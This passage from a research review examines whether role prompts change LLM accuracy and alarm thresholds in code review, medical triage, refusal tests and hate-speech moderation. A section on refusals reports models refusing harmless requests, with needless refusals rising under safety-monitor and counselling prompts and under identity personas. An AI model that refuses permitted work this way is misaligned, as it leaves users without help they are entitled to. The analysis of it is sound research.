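| Qwen3 32B | Zhuang and colleagues | 84.1% | 85.6% |

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a role helps only when the model has an accurate idea of what the expert knows, which would favour larger models. The Qwen3 results fit this, but they cover only four models from one family. In the same study, repeating the role prompt several times in one language raised Qwen3 8B's score from 78.2% to as much as 81.5%. Repetition adds no expertise, so at least some gains from a longer prompt do not come from the profession it names.

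### Answers that flip both ways

A role can change many individual answers while barely changing the average score. Kim and colleagues compared individual answers on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions. With a role, the model got 40 questions right that it had got wrong without one (15.75%), and 35 wrong that it had got right (13.78%). Although 75 results changed, the score rose by only five questions.

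Rerunning the plain prompt also changes answers, so changed answers alone don't show that the role gave the model a different way of seeing the problems. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that it is wrong on one run and right on the next is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on 60% of the questions and always gets the same result on the others. Between two runs of the same prompt, 15% of the answers would then change from wrong to right and another 15% from right to wrong, about as many as Kim and colleagues saw. Their comparison doesn't include a second run of the plain prompt, so it can't show how many of the changes the role caused.

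On Coin Flip, adding a role changed 4% of the answers from wrong to right and 18% from right to wrong. Rerunning the same prompt should not produce such an imbalance. But in the main experiment, which averaged three runs, a role raised GPT-4's score on Coin Flip by 9 points and GPT-3.5's by 12, and lowered Llama 3 8B's by less than one. The harm evidently depends on the model or the exact role.

Gains and losses can also cancel out across subjects. Zhuang and colleagues report that with an expert role, Qwen3 4B improved in 27 of MMLU's 57 subjects and got worse in 26, which is much like what random variation would produce. Qwen3 32B improved in 34 and got worse in 14, which is harder to attribute to chance.

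A change of wording could also flip answers, whatever the new wording means. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested this by comparing a wide range of roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between roles than between paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets. So the content of a role does affect results, though it doesn't reliably raise accuracy.

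### The best role for each question

In one analysis, Zheng and colleagues counted the model as right on a question if it answered correctly under at least one of the 162 roles. Scored this way, roles looked very effective, and accuracy rose well above that of the plain prompt. One could read this as proof that the right expert exists for every question and that developers only have to find it.

Keeping the best of 162 attempts will produce a good result. If a model guesses at random among four options, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − 0.75^k, which is 94% for ten attempts and practically 100% for 162. Real models are less random, because they often repeat the same mistake. A fair test would therefore compare the best of 162 role prompts with the best of 162 reruns of the plain prompt, which Zheng and colleagues did not do.

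One study tested whether the best role could be picked in advance by matching the role to the question's wording, predicting the question's field, or training a classifier to choose among the roles. Most of these methods did barely better than choosing a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse. If particular experts suited particular questions, at least one of these methods should have picked up more of the pattern.

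Kim and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. Their system answers once with a role and once without, then has the model judge which answer is better. With GPT-4 it scored 76.9% on AQuA, using just under four model calls per question on average. A majority vote over several runs without a role scored 70.9%, and a vote over several runs with a role scored 73.2%. The system beat both votes, but the gain may come from the judging step rather than the role. Isolating the role's effect would require a comparison in which the same judge chooses between two answers produced without a role.

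One of the voting results suggests a real effect. On a test of tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4 scored 59.2% by voting with a role and 46.0% by voting without one. Both scores came from voting, so extra runs can't explain the 13-point gap. GPT-3.5 scored 34% with and without the role.

### Is it easier to take ability away?

A role adds no knowledge but could lead a model to use less of the knowledge it has, so one would expect low-skilled roles to lower scores more easily than expert roles raise them.

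Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. In the largest Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, accuracy followed the stated level in 51% to 88% of tasks. The smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant pattern. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points per level, but the graduate role did not fit this trend. That would be expected if the higher levels were just approaching what the model could already do. The fidelity score alone is not enough to confirm this, because it measures only the order of the roles, not where the plain prompt falls among them.

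Names and colours in role prompts also lowered some models' scores by many points. A role written in Khmer cut Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 61.1% to 33.3%, although the questions stayed in English. No expert role in these studies of factual knowledge raised a score by nearly as much.

Still, models don't play a weak student very faithfully. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models including GPT-5 judged the difficulty of exam questions in the role of a weak, average or good student. The effects were mixed and mostly small, but the weak role tended to make models better at identifying hard questions and worse at identifying easy ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines hit rate and precision, GPT-4.1's score for hard questions rose from 0.189 to 0.575, probably because the role lowered its threshold for calling a question hard.

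### Newer models

Some recent work still reports benefits. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports several cases in which a role worked better than both a plain prompt and an instruction to reason step by step, but the models tested include small, older ones such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B.

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested a much newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with professional profiles of about 2,500 words each. Each profile opens with a role, then describes the profession's methods, tools and common mistakes. The model answered 4,488 questions from nine science benchmarks under five system prompts: "You are a helpful assistant", the profile's opening sentence, the whole profile, a general guide to scientific rigour, and a profile from an unrelated field. A program graded the answers, so an impressive style could not raise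 the score.

The full profile scored 0.6 points below the helpful assistant, with a margin from −1.5 to +0.2. It did no better than the single sentence or the profile from the wrong field, and it cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much per answer. Kassis works for the company that makes the profiles, so the result went against the author's interest.

The study also shows how easily technical failures can make a role appear to improve accuracy. On one benchmark, 27.9% of calls with the short assistant prompt failed for technical reasons, compared with 1.2% of those with the full profile. Without retries, the full profile would have appeared to raise accuracy by 17.6 percentage points. The unrelated profile had the same advantage, so expertise did not cause it.

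The model did worse with the profile on longer tasks. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required data analysis, Gemini solved 56.7% when prompted as a helpful assistant and 46.7% with the profile, averaged over three runs. The model had to process the long profile again at every step, and it ran out of time or tokens in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 as a helpful assistant. In the first run, about 88% of the attempts that finished succeeded with either prompt.

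Kassis tested Flash models, Google's faster, cheaper line, at a low reasoning setting, so the largest current models could respond differently. Tests graded by a program also leave out most open-ended work. On open-ended tasks, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found only small overall differences, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares gains in expert depth with losses in reliability.

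One of the nine benchmarks resembles a reviewer's job. Gemini read 400 steps from laboratory protocols and decided whether each contained an error, such as a wrong reagent or temperature. Accuracy was 1.3 points lower with the matching profile than with the assistant prompt (margin −4.8 to +2.3). Accuracy combines missed errors and false alarms, so the profile could still have changed how readily the model reported errors.

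## Whether a reviewer role finds more defects in code

A typical prompt for code review gives the model a job title, lists problems to look for and describes the report it should write. If the model finds more defects, any of the three could be the reason. Researchers can attribute the improvement to the title only if they change nothing else, but most studies of code review change several things at once.

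### The job title on its own

Some early evidence on security prompts comes from a study that tested models on writing code, not reviewing it. In *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 150 programming tasks that can easily lead to insecure code to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then ran security scanners on the results. Changing the prompting technique reduced the number of security weaknesses, most noticeably in advanced models such as GPT-4. The most promising technique had the model criticise its own code and then improve it.

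Scanners count only the weaknesses they can recognise. In the billing function, for example, a scanner would probably catch the SQL injection but not the missing permission check. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Bruni and colleagues that tested both a role and this kind of self-criticism. A "security-aware persona prefix" reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%, while repeated criticism and improvement reached 68.7%. But 56% was the best result across three models, and this kind of prefix mentions security as well as assigning a role.

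In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a role title alone on finding flaws. They wrote 24 vulnerable programs in C and Python, with a repaired version of each, and asked models whether each program contained a particular weakness, such as SQL injection. One prompt had only the question and the code. Two others added a role, either "helpful assistant" or "security expert".

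| Correct answers out of 48 | Question only | Helpful assistant | Security expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat-bison (Google) | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| codechat-bison (Google) | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Code Llama 34B | 29 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 30 | 28 |
| All five (out of 240) | 130 | 128 | 127 |

A model that gave the same answer every time would score 24, so none of the five models did well. When told to act as security experts, they got three fewer answers right in total than when given only the question.

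Ullah and colleagues also used the security role in two longer prompts that contained worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and they tested a matching version of each without the role. Over all three pairs of prompts, the five models gave 437 correct answers with the role and 437 without it, out of just under 700 in each case. Individual scores did change with the role, as GPT-3.5 gave five more correct answers in one pair and Code Llama gave five fewer in another.

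Each question already named the weakness, so the role could help only by improving the model's judgment of the code, and the totals show no sign that it did. With an open question such as "Is this code vulnerable?", a role could also help by suggesting what to look for.

Ullah and colleagues report that role prompts did slightly better overall (p = 0.1, short of the usual standard for significance). But they compared the best of ten prompts with a role to the best of only seven without one. Some of the role prompts also described how security experts work through code. The best prompt was the security role with worked examples for chat-bison, the bare question for Code Llama, and step-by-step reasoning for GPT-4.

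Accuracy can also hide a rise in false alarms. In a separate check with ten runs per prompt, GPT-4 correctly cleared a repaired database program every time when it saw only the question. When told to act as a security expert, it wrongly flagged the same program every time. On a C program with a real flaw, it found the flaw in none of the ten runs with the question alone and in one of ten with the expert role. The role therefore added ten false alarms and one correct detection, though two programs are too few to establish a general pattern.

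*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Engineering for Large Language Models-based Code Review Automation* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on a related task, revising code in response to a reviewer's comment. The model did best with worked examples and no persona.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones might respond differently. One recent experiment did find a large effect on hit rates. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied the system prompt and the user's request separately, making each either neutral or focused on security. With both neutral, Gemini 3 Flash had a hit rate of 52.8%. A security-focused request alone raised it to 67.4%, and a security-focused system prompt alone raised it to 98.5%. When both focused on security, the hit rate was 85.7%, lower than with the system prompt alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern.

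The system prompt clearly changed how the models behaved. But a "security-oriented" system prompt can contain much more than a job title, and without the matching false-alarm rate, a hit rate of 98.5% is not evidence of better detection.

### Naming the problem and explaining how to check for it

If a reviewer role works mainly by suggesting what to look for, a list of problems should work at least as well. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) found that adding a list from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw, significantly improved several models' detection of security defects. The paper recommends a short list because including all 75 types had lowered accuracy in an earlier experiment. For writing code, *Securing AI-Generated Code* describes a consensus that guidance on specific weaknesses works better than a general instruction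 to be secure.

A list of moderate length can also make detection worse. Peng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *iCodeReviewer*, gave two models a list of about 30 types of weakness and compared the results with those from a simple request to report any security issue. They used 345 programs in which a company's developers had found real issues and 337 that the developers had confirmed as false alarms. The false alarms make good test items because someone had already found them suspicious. With the list, Qwen 2.5's hit rate fell from 41.3% to 30.8%, and its precision fell from 73.6% to 62.5%. Both measures also fell for DeepSeek R1.

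In one example, the list led Qwen to report command injection in a program that runs no system commands. But three engineers who read the comments preferred those written with the list. They judged 32.5% of Qwen's comments explicit and fully accurate with the list, and 21.7% without it.

Detailed instructions for each problem worked much better than the list. Peng and colleagues' system has 38 "prompt experts", each of which is a procedure for checking one type of issue. To find a memory leak, where a program reserves memory and never releases it, the model goes through three steps:

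1. It works out which functions call which, and what any external functions do.
2. It traces every path from the point where the program reserves memory to the end of the function.
3. It decides whether any of those paths fails to release the memory.

An integer overflow occurs when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. To check for one, the model judges whether the program uses the result of a calculation somewhere dangerous, such as to set the size of a block of memory, and whether it checks the values first. Ordinary software then reports an issue if the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. The software also decides which procedures to run. For example, it checks for a bad pointer only if the program uses pointers.

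Peng and colleagues then replaced every procedure with a single question about whether the issue exists. The system's F1 score, which combines hit rate and precision, fell from 64.0% to 47.2%. The hit rate dropped from 62.7% to 43.3%, while precision stayed at about 75%. This looks like a real difference in detection, because a reviewer that finds more only by lowering its threshold for reporting an issue normally loses precision.

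The simpler version still named each issue, so the gain came from explaining how to check for it. For the billing function, similar instructions would have the model identify which users can request an invoice and which line of code stops them from opening someone else's. The prompt "You are a security researcher" doesn't include these steps.

The procedures require more model calls than a single question, which may account for some of the gain. The company's developers wrote the procedures, and Peng and colleagues tested them only on the company's code with one model, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere.

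### A full review prompt on production code

Commercial review tools tend to put everything into one prompt. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, measured what such a prompt adds. They ran DeepSec, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Vercel Labs, on about 150 files of a production program that passes requests to language models. Nobody had yet published the program's vulnerabilities, so the models could not recall them.

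DeepSec first picks out suspicious files by matching patterns, and a model then investigates them and reports what it finds. In a new session, the same model rechecks its reports and drops any that fail. Galea Curmi and Wilde had a different model review the remaining reports, and counted a new vulnerability as confirmed only if a working demonstration reproduced it.

The minimal prompt told the model that it was reviewing source code for security vulnerabilities, and gave a few rules about which files to skip. The engineered prompt opened with "You are a world-class security researcher" and told the model to think like an attacker. It also included:

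- a scale for rating severity;
- a table of 27 categories of vulnerability;
- guidance on avoiding false reports, such as checking whether other code already blocks the attack;
- a catalogue of ways to get around login and permission checks.

The table of categories has a row for each of the two flaws in the billing function. One is SQL injection, and the other is looking up a record by a user-supplied ID without checking who owns it.

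| Model | Confirmed vulnerabilities, minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | False-report rate, minimal prompt | Engineered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 32.3% | 20.8% |

The figures are averages of two runs. The false-report rate is the share of a model's reports that reviewers rejected or could not confirm. It differs from a false-alarm rate, which cannot be calculated from an open-ended review.

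Three of the models found more vulnerabilities, and a smaller share of their reports were false, which a lower threshold for reporting would not normally produce on its own. GLM-5.1 gained the most, but its false reports rose from about 5 to about 28 per run, so its threshold probably also fell. GPT-5.5's gain of 6.5 is small compared with the variation between its runs. With the minimal prompt, it found 88 vulnerabilities in one run and 72 in the other.

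These results don't separate the effect of the role from that of the rest of the engineered prompt. The category table could have widened the search, and the guidance on false reports could have improved precision, whatever role the model was given. Even the minimal condition included a role at one stage, because the prompt for rechecking reports also began by calling the model a world-class security researcher.

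The models also did more work with the engineered prompt. The cost per run rose from $13.30 to $70.80 for GLM-5.1 and from $6.40 to $19.90 for Composer-2.5. Galea Curmi and Wilde took the engineered-prompt results from their main benchmark and the minimal-prompt results from a separate experiment. Six other conditions in that experiment used the engineered prompt with added information about the program. GLM-5.1 found only 31.5 to 42 vulnerabilities in those conditions, at $13 to $24 per run. The added information may have distracted the model. But the two sets of runs may also have differed in some way other than the prompt, in which case the prompt had a smaller effect than the table suggests.

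In the main benchmark, 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it found quite different security vulnerabilities, although all used the engineered prompt and therefore the same role. Over two runs each, they found a total of 265 confirmed root causes of vulnerabilities. The best combination found 160 of these (60.4%), and 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model.

Some of that variety is chance. GPT-5.5 found 111 vulnerabilities over its two runs, and only 62 appeared in both. If a team gave GPT-5.5 a second role and it found 20 new vulnerabilities, simply rerunning the same prompt might well have found more new ones.

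### Defects that a reviewer notices and lets through

A reviewer can describe a defect accurately and still approve the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches (proposed code changes) to the web framework Django. Other AI agents had written the patches, and all 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

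The models approved an incorrect patch in 290 of 495 reviews. In 111 of those approvals, they named the defect in their written feedback, and in another 64 they named part of it. Only 106 of the approvals raised no concern. Across all 495 reviews, the models named the defect in 257 but rejected the patch in only 146 of those. They caught 41% of the incorrect patches if a catch means rejecting the patch, and 52% if it means naming the defect.

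Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. The models were prompted to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Language models did the classification and no human checked it, so the counts are approximate.

The production-code study found a similar pattern. When models rechecked their own reports, they explicitly rejected 1,232, of which later review found that 680 described real defects. Many of these 680 duplicated reports the model had kept. Counting each defect once per run, the models kept 3,979 real defects and discarded 455.

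Shen and colleagues used one prompt throughout, so they did not test roles. But their results show how a role could raise the hit rate without helping a model notice more defects. A model told to act as a strict security reviewer might write the same comment about the same line but reject the patch instead of approving it. That might be useful to a team that relies on the verdict to block bad code, but it would be much less useful to a team whose engineers read every comment. Both teams would have to deal with any additional false alarms.

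Comparing the comments under both prompts would help show whether the role changed the model's search for defects or its decision to reject. If the role makes a model reject more patches but name no more defects, it has probably changed only the decision. More effort seems to have changed both to some extent. Between low and high effort, the share of wrong patches that Opus approved fell from 67% to 45%, and the share it rejected for the right reason rose from 22% to 40%. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at either setting. Shen and colleagues could not tell how much of this improvement came from noticing more and how much from taking the same concerns more seriously.

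### When the report changes the verdict

The required output can also affect a reviewer's decision. In Farrag's study, models wrongly rejected more programs when they had to explain the problem, and more still when they also had to propose a fix. Before faulty labels were corrected, the models rejected 10.6% of the supposedly correct programs with a verdict alone, 14.0% with an explanation and 16.0% with an explanation and a fix.

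Before the correction, 158 of 2,537 paired verdicts on these programs changed from accept to reject when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, and only 22 changed the other way. The models already caught nearly every buggy program with the shortest prompt, so longer prompts could hardly raise the detection rate, but they made the reviews more useful. When a model correctly rejected a program, its explanation almost always identified the planted defect, and 93.1% of its fixes passed the tests.

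Farrag kept the same persona line in all three prompts, so the role cannot account for the extra false alarms. An expert role might increase false alarms in the same way if it leads a model to explain more and suggest more repairs. Researchers testing a role should therefore request the same kind of report with and without it.

Some of the rejections counted as false alarms were correct. One search of the rejections found 39 programs that had been mislabelled as correct, and in 29 of them a model had already named the defect. Real false alarms can do damage if a developer applies the suggested fix. After Farrag removed the programs that had proved defective, 35 of the 121 fixes that models proposed for correct programs failed the tests or did not run.

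## How roles move the threshold for raising an alarm

Triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, involves a tradeoff between sending healthy people to an emergency department, which wastes beds, and keeping stroke patients at home, which can be fatal. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested how an expert role affects that tradeoff. It used the records of 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, plus 201 routine cases. A model read each case and answered A for staying at home, B for routine care or C for emergency care.

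All five models specialise in medicine. Four are versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifth is MedGemma 27B. A single sentence in the system prompt described the model as an emergency physician or an emergency nurse. The models also answered with no role and as a "helpful assistant" for comparison. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so this experiment isolates the effect of a job title better than most of the experiments on code review.

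### Better on emergencies, worse on routine cases

The two medical roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points but often lowered it on the routine cases, by about 10 points. The models also answered "emergency" more often in a medical role. In HuatuoGPT-o1 7B, the share of all cases given this answer rose by as much as 21 points.

A lower threshold could produce this pattern almost by itself. In an invented example, a model with no role sends 60% of the real emergencies and 10% of the routine cases to emergency care. With the role, it sends 80% and 20%. Accuracy rises by 20 points on emergencies and falls by 10 on routine cases, much as in the study. But d′, the measure of how well the model separates the two groups, rises only from 1.53 to 1.68, while the threshold c falls from 0.51 to 0. If d′ had stayed at 1.53 and the model had still sent 20% of the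 routine cases, it would have caught 76% of the emergencies. With only 201 routine cases, the margin of error on each d′ would be more than ±0.2, so the small rise could be chance.

The published results fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Abdullahi and colleagues report how much each role changed accuracy compared with no role, but don't give separate hit and false-alarm rates. Some of the new errors on routine cases may have been confusions between A and B, which raise no alarm. The largest gain and the largest loss may also come from different models. The net gain over all cases was modest. Emergency-department patients outnumber routine cases seven to one, so if a 20-point gain were typical, it would have far outweighed a 10-point loss, unless the overall figure gives the two groups equal weight.

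The study's "risk sensitivity" is the number of unnecessary escalations divided by the number of missed urgent cases, so despite its name it is not the sensitivity measure d′. Medical roles raised it by up to 0.76. A lower threshold would increase this ratio, but so would better detection that reduced misses without changing the number of unnecessary escalations. The drop in accuracy on routine cases is better evidence for a lower threshold.

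Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that a professional role changes how a model makes decisions, "beyond surface-level style". That seems right, since the models chose different answers. But a lower threshold would also change a model's decisions, so their conclusion could hold even if the role didn't improve the model's medical judgment. They also found that calibration improved by about 20 points on emergencies and got worse on routine cases. This may partly count the change in accuracy a second time. If a model stays 90% confident while its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its overconfidence falls from 30 points to 10.

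The role may also have given the models information about the patient. An emergency physician's patient has already come to an emergency department and is probably sicker than someone asking for advice from home. Stating how common a problem is can move a threshold a lot. In Laubrock's experiment on AI-written texts, it changed c by 1.19 on average, more than twice the shift in the triage example. If the emergency role works like this, a sentence about where the patient is might work as well, and would be easier to correct when the patient is somewhere else.

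### A cautious doctor can err either way

Abdullahi and colleagues also told the models to be a "bold" or a "cautious" emergency physician. The cautious role produced slightly more "emergency" verdicts than the bold one in HuatuoGPT-o1 72B (72% of cases against 69%), but slightly fewer in MedGemma (85% against 87%). In three of the five models, both styles produced slightly more emergency verdicts than the plain physician role.

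The ratio of unnecessary escalations to missed urgent cases was just as inconsistent. For HuatuoGPT-o1 72B, it was 0.01 with the plain physician role and 0.14 with the cautious one, so the model missed urgent cases far more often than it escalated unnecessarily in both roles. For MedGemma, the bold style raised the ratio from 0.53 to 0.73. The word "cautious" may be part of the problem, because it can describe either a doctor who takes no chances with a patient or one who is slow to declare an emergency.

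### What the judges and clinicians preferred

The team also compared answers to 466 patient questions that invite unsafe advice. Three models ranked the answers with the roles hidden, and on average they ranked the medical roles higher for safety, helpfulness and accuracy. But two of the three judges were HuatuoGPT models that had also produced answers. On individual cases, the judges agreed little more often than chance would predict (chance-corrected agreement was between 0 and 0.1, where 1 is perfect). They also ranked the medical roles' triage explanations higher on emergencies, but this advantage shrank or disappeared on routine cases.

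Three clinicians, who are also co-authors, then compared pairs of answers without seeing the roles. Abdullahi and colleagues had picked 25 pairs in which all three model judges favoured a medical role and 25 in which all three favoured a non-medical one, so a clinician who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical role's answer half the time. When the clinicians were at least 50% confident, they chose it for safety 77.5% of the time. This is doubtful support for the model judges, although Abdullahi and colleagues cite it as such. Unless the confident choices came mostly from the first 25 pairs, the clinicians often chose the medical role's answer where the judges had favoured the other.

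The clinicians were much less confident when choosing between triage explanations, reporting low confidence in 95.9% of their choices. Even on safety, their moderate agreement with one another (0.43) is based on just 16 responses. These preferences suggest that the medical roles produced advice that doctors find safer, but they provide little evidence about whether the models sent the right patients to hospital.

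### Refusals need harmless requests too

A refusal is also an alarm, because it marks a request as too dangerous to answer. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B the role of a "Safety Monitor" and tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Refusals rose from 42 to 56 (53.2% to 70.9%) on a test of only 79 prompts. The sentence "You are a safety monitor" alone accounted for 7 of the 14 additional refusals. The full prompt, about 150 tokens long, also told the model to consider the intent behind a request and to avoid unnecessary refusals.

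Other models responded differently. In the main comparison, the same role raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from 19.0% to 29.1% and left Mistral 7B's unchanged at 68.4%. Two reasoning models refused nothing, with or without the role. By default, each model also judged whether its own answers counted as refusals, so all of these figures are somewhat uncertain.

A larger problem is that every scored request was harmful, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. A test of whether the safety monitor recognises danger better also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is an ordinary computing question. XSTest, a widely used test, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe.

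Tests that use only easy harmless requests can miss needless refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared several defences against jailbreaks, including two that add text to the prompt. With either of them, models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions on average. On XSTest's safe prompts, however, the refusal rate started at 12% and rose by 8 percentage points with one and 16 with the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, measures needless refusals and harmful answers together for the same reason.

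*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tests a long system prompt, based on crisis counselling, that tells the model how to decline a dangerous request kindly and where to send the person for help. With "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3.5 27B refused 63.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 12.4% of its safe ones. With the counselling prompt, it refused 78.5% of the unsafe prompts and 24.0% of the safe ones. By the standard formulas, d′ went from 1.49 to 1.50 while c fell from 0.41 to −0.04, so the model's threshold for refusing dropped while its ability to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones barely changed. The rise in correct refusals is close to the one Hu and colleagues report for their safety monitor.

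The counselling prompt is not a job title, so its results don't prove that the safety monitor role only lowered the model's threshold for raising an alarm. But both prompts told the model not to overreact to harmless questions, and needless refusals still nearly doubled under the counselling prompt. Telling a model to balance caution with helpfulness evidently doesn't guarantee that it will do so.

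Roles with no connection to safety can also cause refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to do harmless labelling tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. Some prompts gave the model one of 15 identities, defined by gender, race, religion or disability. On the offensiveness task, the identities raised the refusal rate by 17 points in Qwen1.5 32B and by 13 in Gemma 2 9B, both of which refused almost nothing without them. Newer Llama and Qwen models mostly stopped refusing, but Gemma 2 refused more than its predecessor. Because the results depended so much on the model and task, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suspect that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas.

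### Hate speech and both kinds of error

Content moderators face the same trade-off between leaving abuse online and removing legitimate speech. Two studies of hate-speech detection report enough data to calculate the rates of both errors, although they gave the models identities and outlooks instead of professions.

In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 1,200 statements about six groups, including Muslims, women and Mexicans. The short version of the role named an identity and added "and a data annotator", while a longer version built a detailed character using background from Wikipedia. The identity sometimes matched the group the statement was about.

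Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, chose roles by their political views. They had models answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 invented characters, then kept the 400 characters per model with the most extreme answers. In those roles, the models judged 10,000 statements or 458 memes. In the table below, the hit rates and false-alarm rates for Gajewska and colleagues are simple averages over the six groups. The false-alarm rates for Civelli and colleagues are calculated from the precision, the hit rate and the share of items flagged.

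| Study and model | Role | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajewska and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 50% | 7% | 1.51 | +0.75 |
| | Same group as the target | 41% | 4% | 1.48 | +0.97 |
| | Different group | 36% | 4% | 1.40 | +1.05 |
| | Same group, detailed character | 58% | 8% | 1.57 | +0.59 |
| Civelli and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B (statements) | Right-wing authoritarian | 74% | 17% | 1.62 | +0.16 |
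| | Left-wing libertarian | 80% | 19% | 1.69 | +0.02 |
| Civelli and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B (statements) | Right-wing authoritarian | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | +0.11 |
| | Left-wing libertarian | 84% | 24% | 1.69 | −0.13 |
| Civelli and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL 32B (memes) | Right-wing authoritarian | 72% | 30% | 1.12 | −0.02 |
| | Left-wing libertarian | 76% | 34% | 1.12 | −0.16 |

In most of these comparisons, the threshold (c) changes more than the sensitivity (d′). The short identity roles raised Gemini's threshold for flagging hate speech compared with no role, whereas the emergency roles seem to have lowered the threshold in triage. Gajewska and colleagues write that prompts without a persona typically fell between the matching and non-matching identities, but in their results for the short roles, the prompt with no persona had the best F1 score in all six groups. The detailed character raised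 the hit rate above that of the plain prompt, but mostly because the model flagged more overall.

Llama 3.1 70B is the main exception, with a gain of 0.2 in d′ for the left-wing roles. With 10,000 statements, that gain is probably not due to chance. It may still reflect agreement with the people who labelled the statements rather than better detection, because people disagree about what counts as hateful. Roles with views closer to the labellers' would appear more accurate.

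On the written statements, Civelli and colleagues found that adding roles changed average accuracy by at most 1.3 points, even though the models tended to defend their assigned side and play down attacks on its opponents. A political role can therefore give a model different thresholds for different targets without changing its average accuracy much.

Even a sensible professional role leaves many false alarms when the problem is rare. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small Claude model, labelled 1.25 million news comments in the role of "a careful content moderator". It flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the non-toxic ones. It flagged 22.3% overall, which implies that about 8% of the comments were toxic and nearly four in five flags were wrong. Haiku had the role throughout, so these figures can't show what the role changed.

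### When a lower threshold is worth having

A role that only moves the threshold can still be useful, if the old threshold was in the wrong place. A reviewer should raise an alarm when the expected harm of staying silent exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm. If p is the probability that the problem is real, that means flagging whenever

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

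If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag any possible problem with more than a 1% chance of being real. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should flag only those with more than a 50% chance.

If the invented triage model answered 1,000 callers to a health line, 20 of whom had an emergency, then with no role it would send 12 of the 20 to hospital, along with 98 people who didn't need to go. With the emergency role, it would send 16 of the 20, along with 196 people who didn't need to go. The role would therefore find 4 more emergencies but cause 98 more unnecessary visits, or about 25 for each additional emergency found. Many people would accept that for strokes, but they might not if the extra visits delayed care for patients who were already waiting.

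Under the bell-curve model, the best threshold also has a formula:

c = ln[(share of sound cases × cost of a false alarm) / (share of real problems × cost of a miss)] / d′

For the health line, with a d′ of 1.53, the best c is about −0.5 if missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and about +1.0 if it is only 10 times as bad. The role moves c from 0.51 to 0, toward the best value in the first case but away from it in the second. In an emergency department, where far more of the patients are seriously ill, the same shift would do much less harm.

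The trade-off changes when every alarm needs human review and there are too few reviewers to check them all. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found no threshold at which automated detection had both high precision and a high hit rate. With the number of moderators that platforms report and the best public models, moderation prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate on average. If moderators already review the most suspicious posts first and stop when they run out of time, a role that lowers the threshold only lengthens the queue. They would read the same posts unless the role also changed the order.

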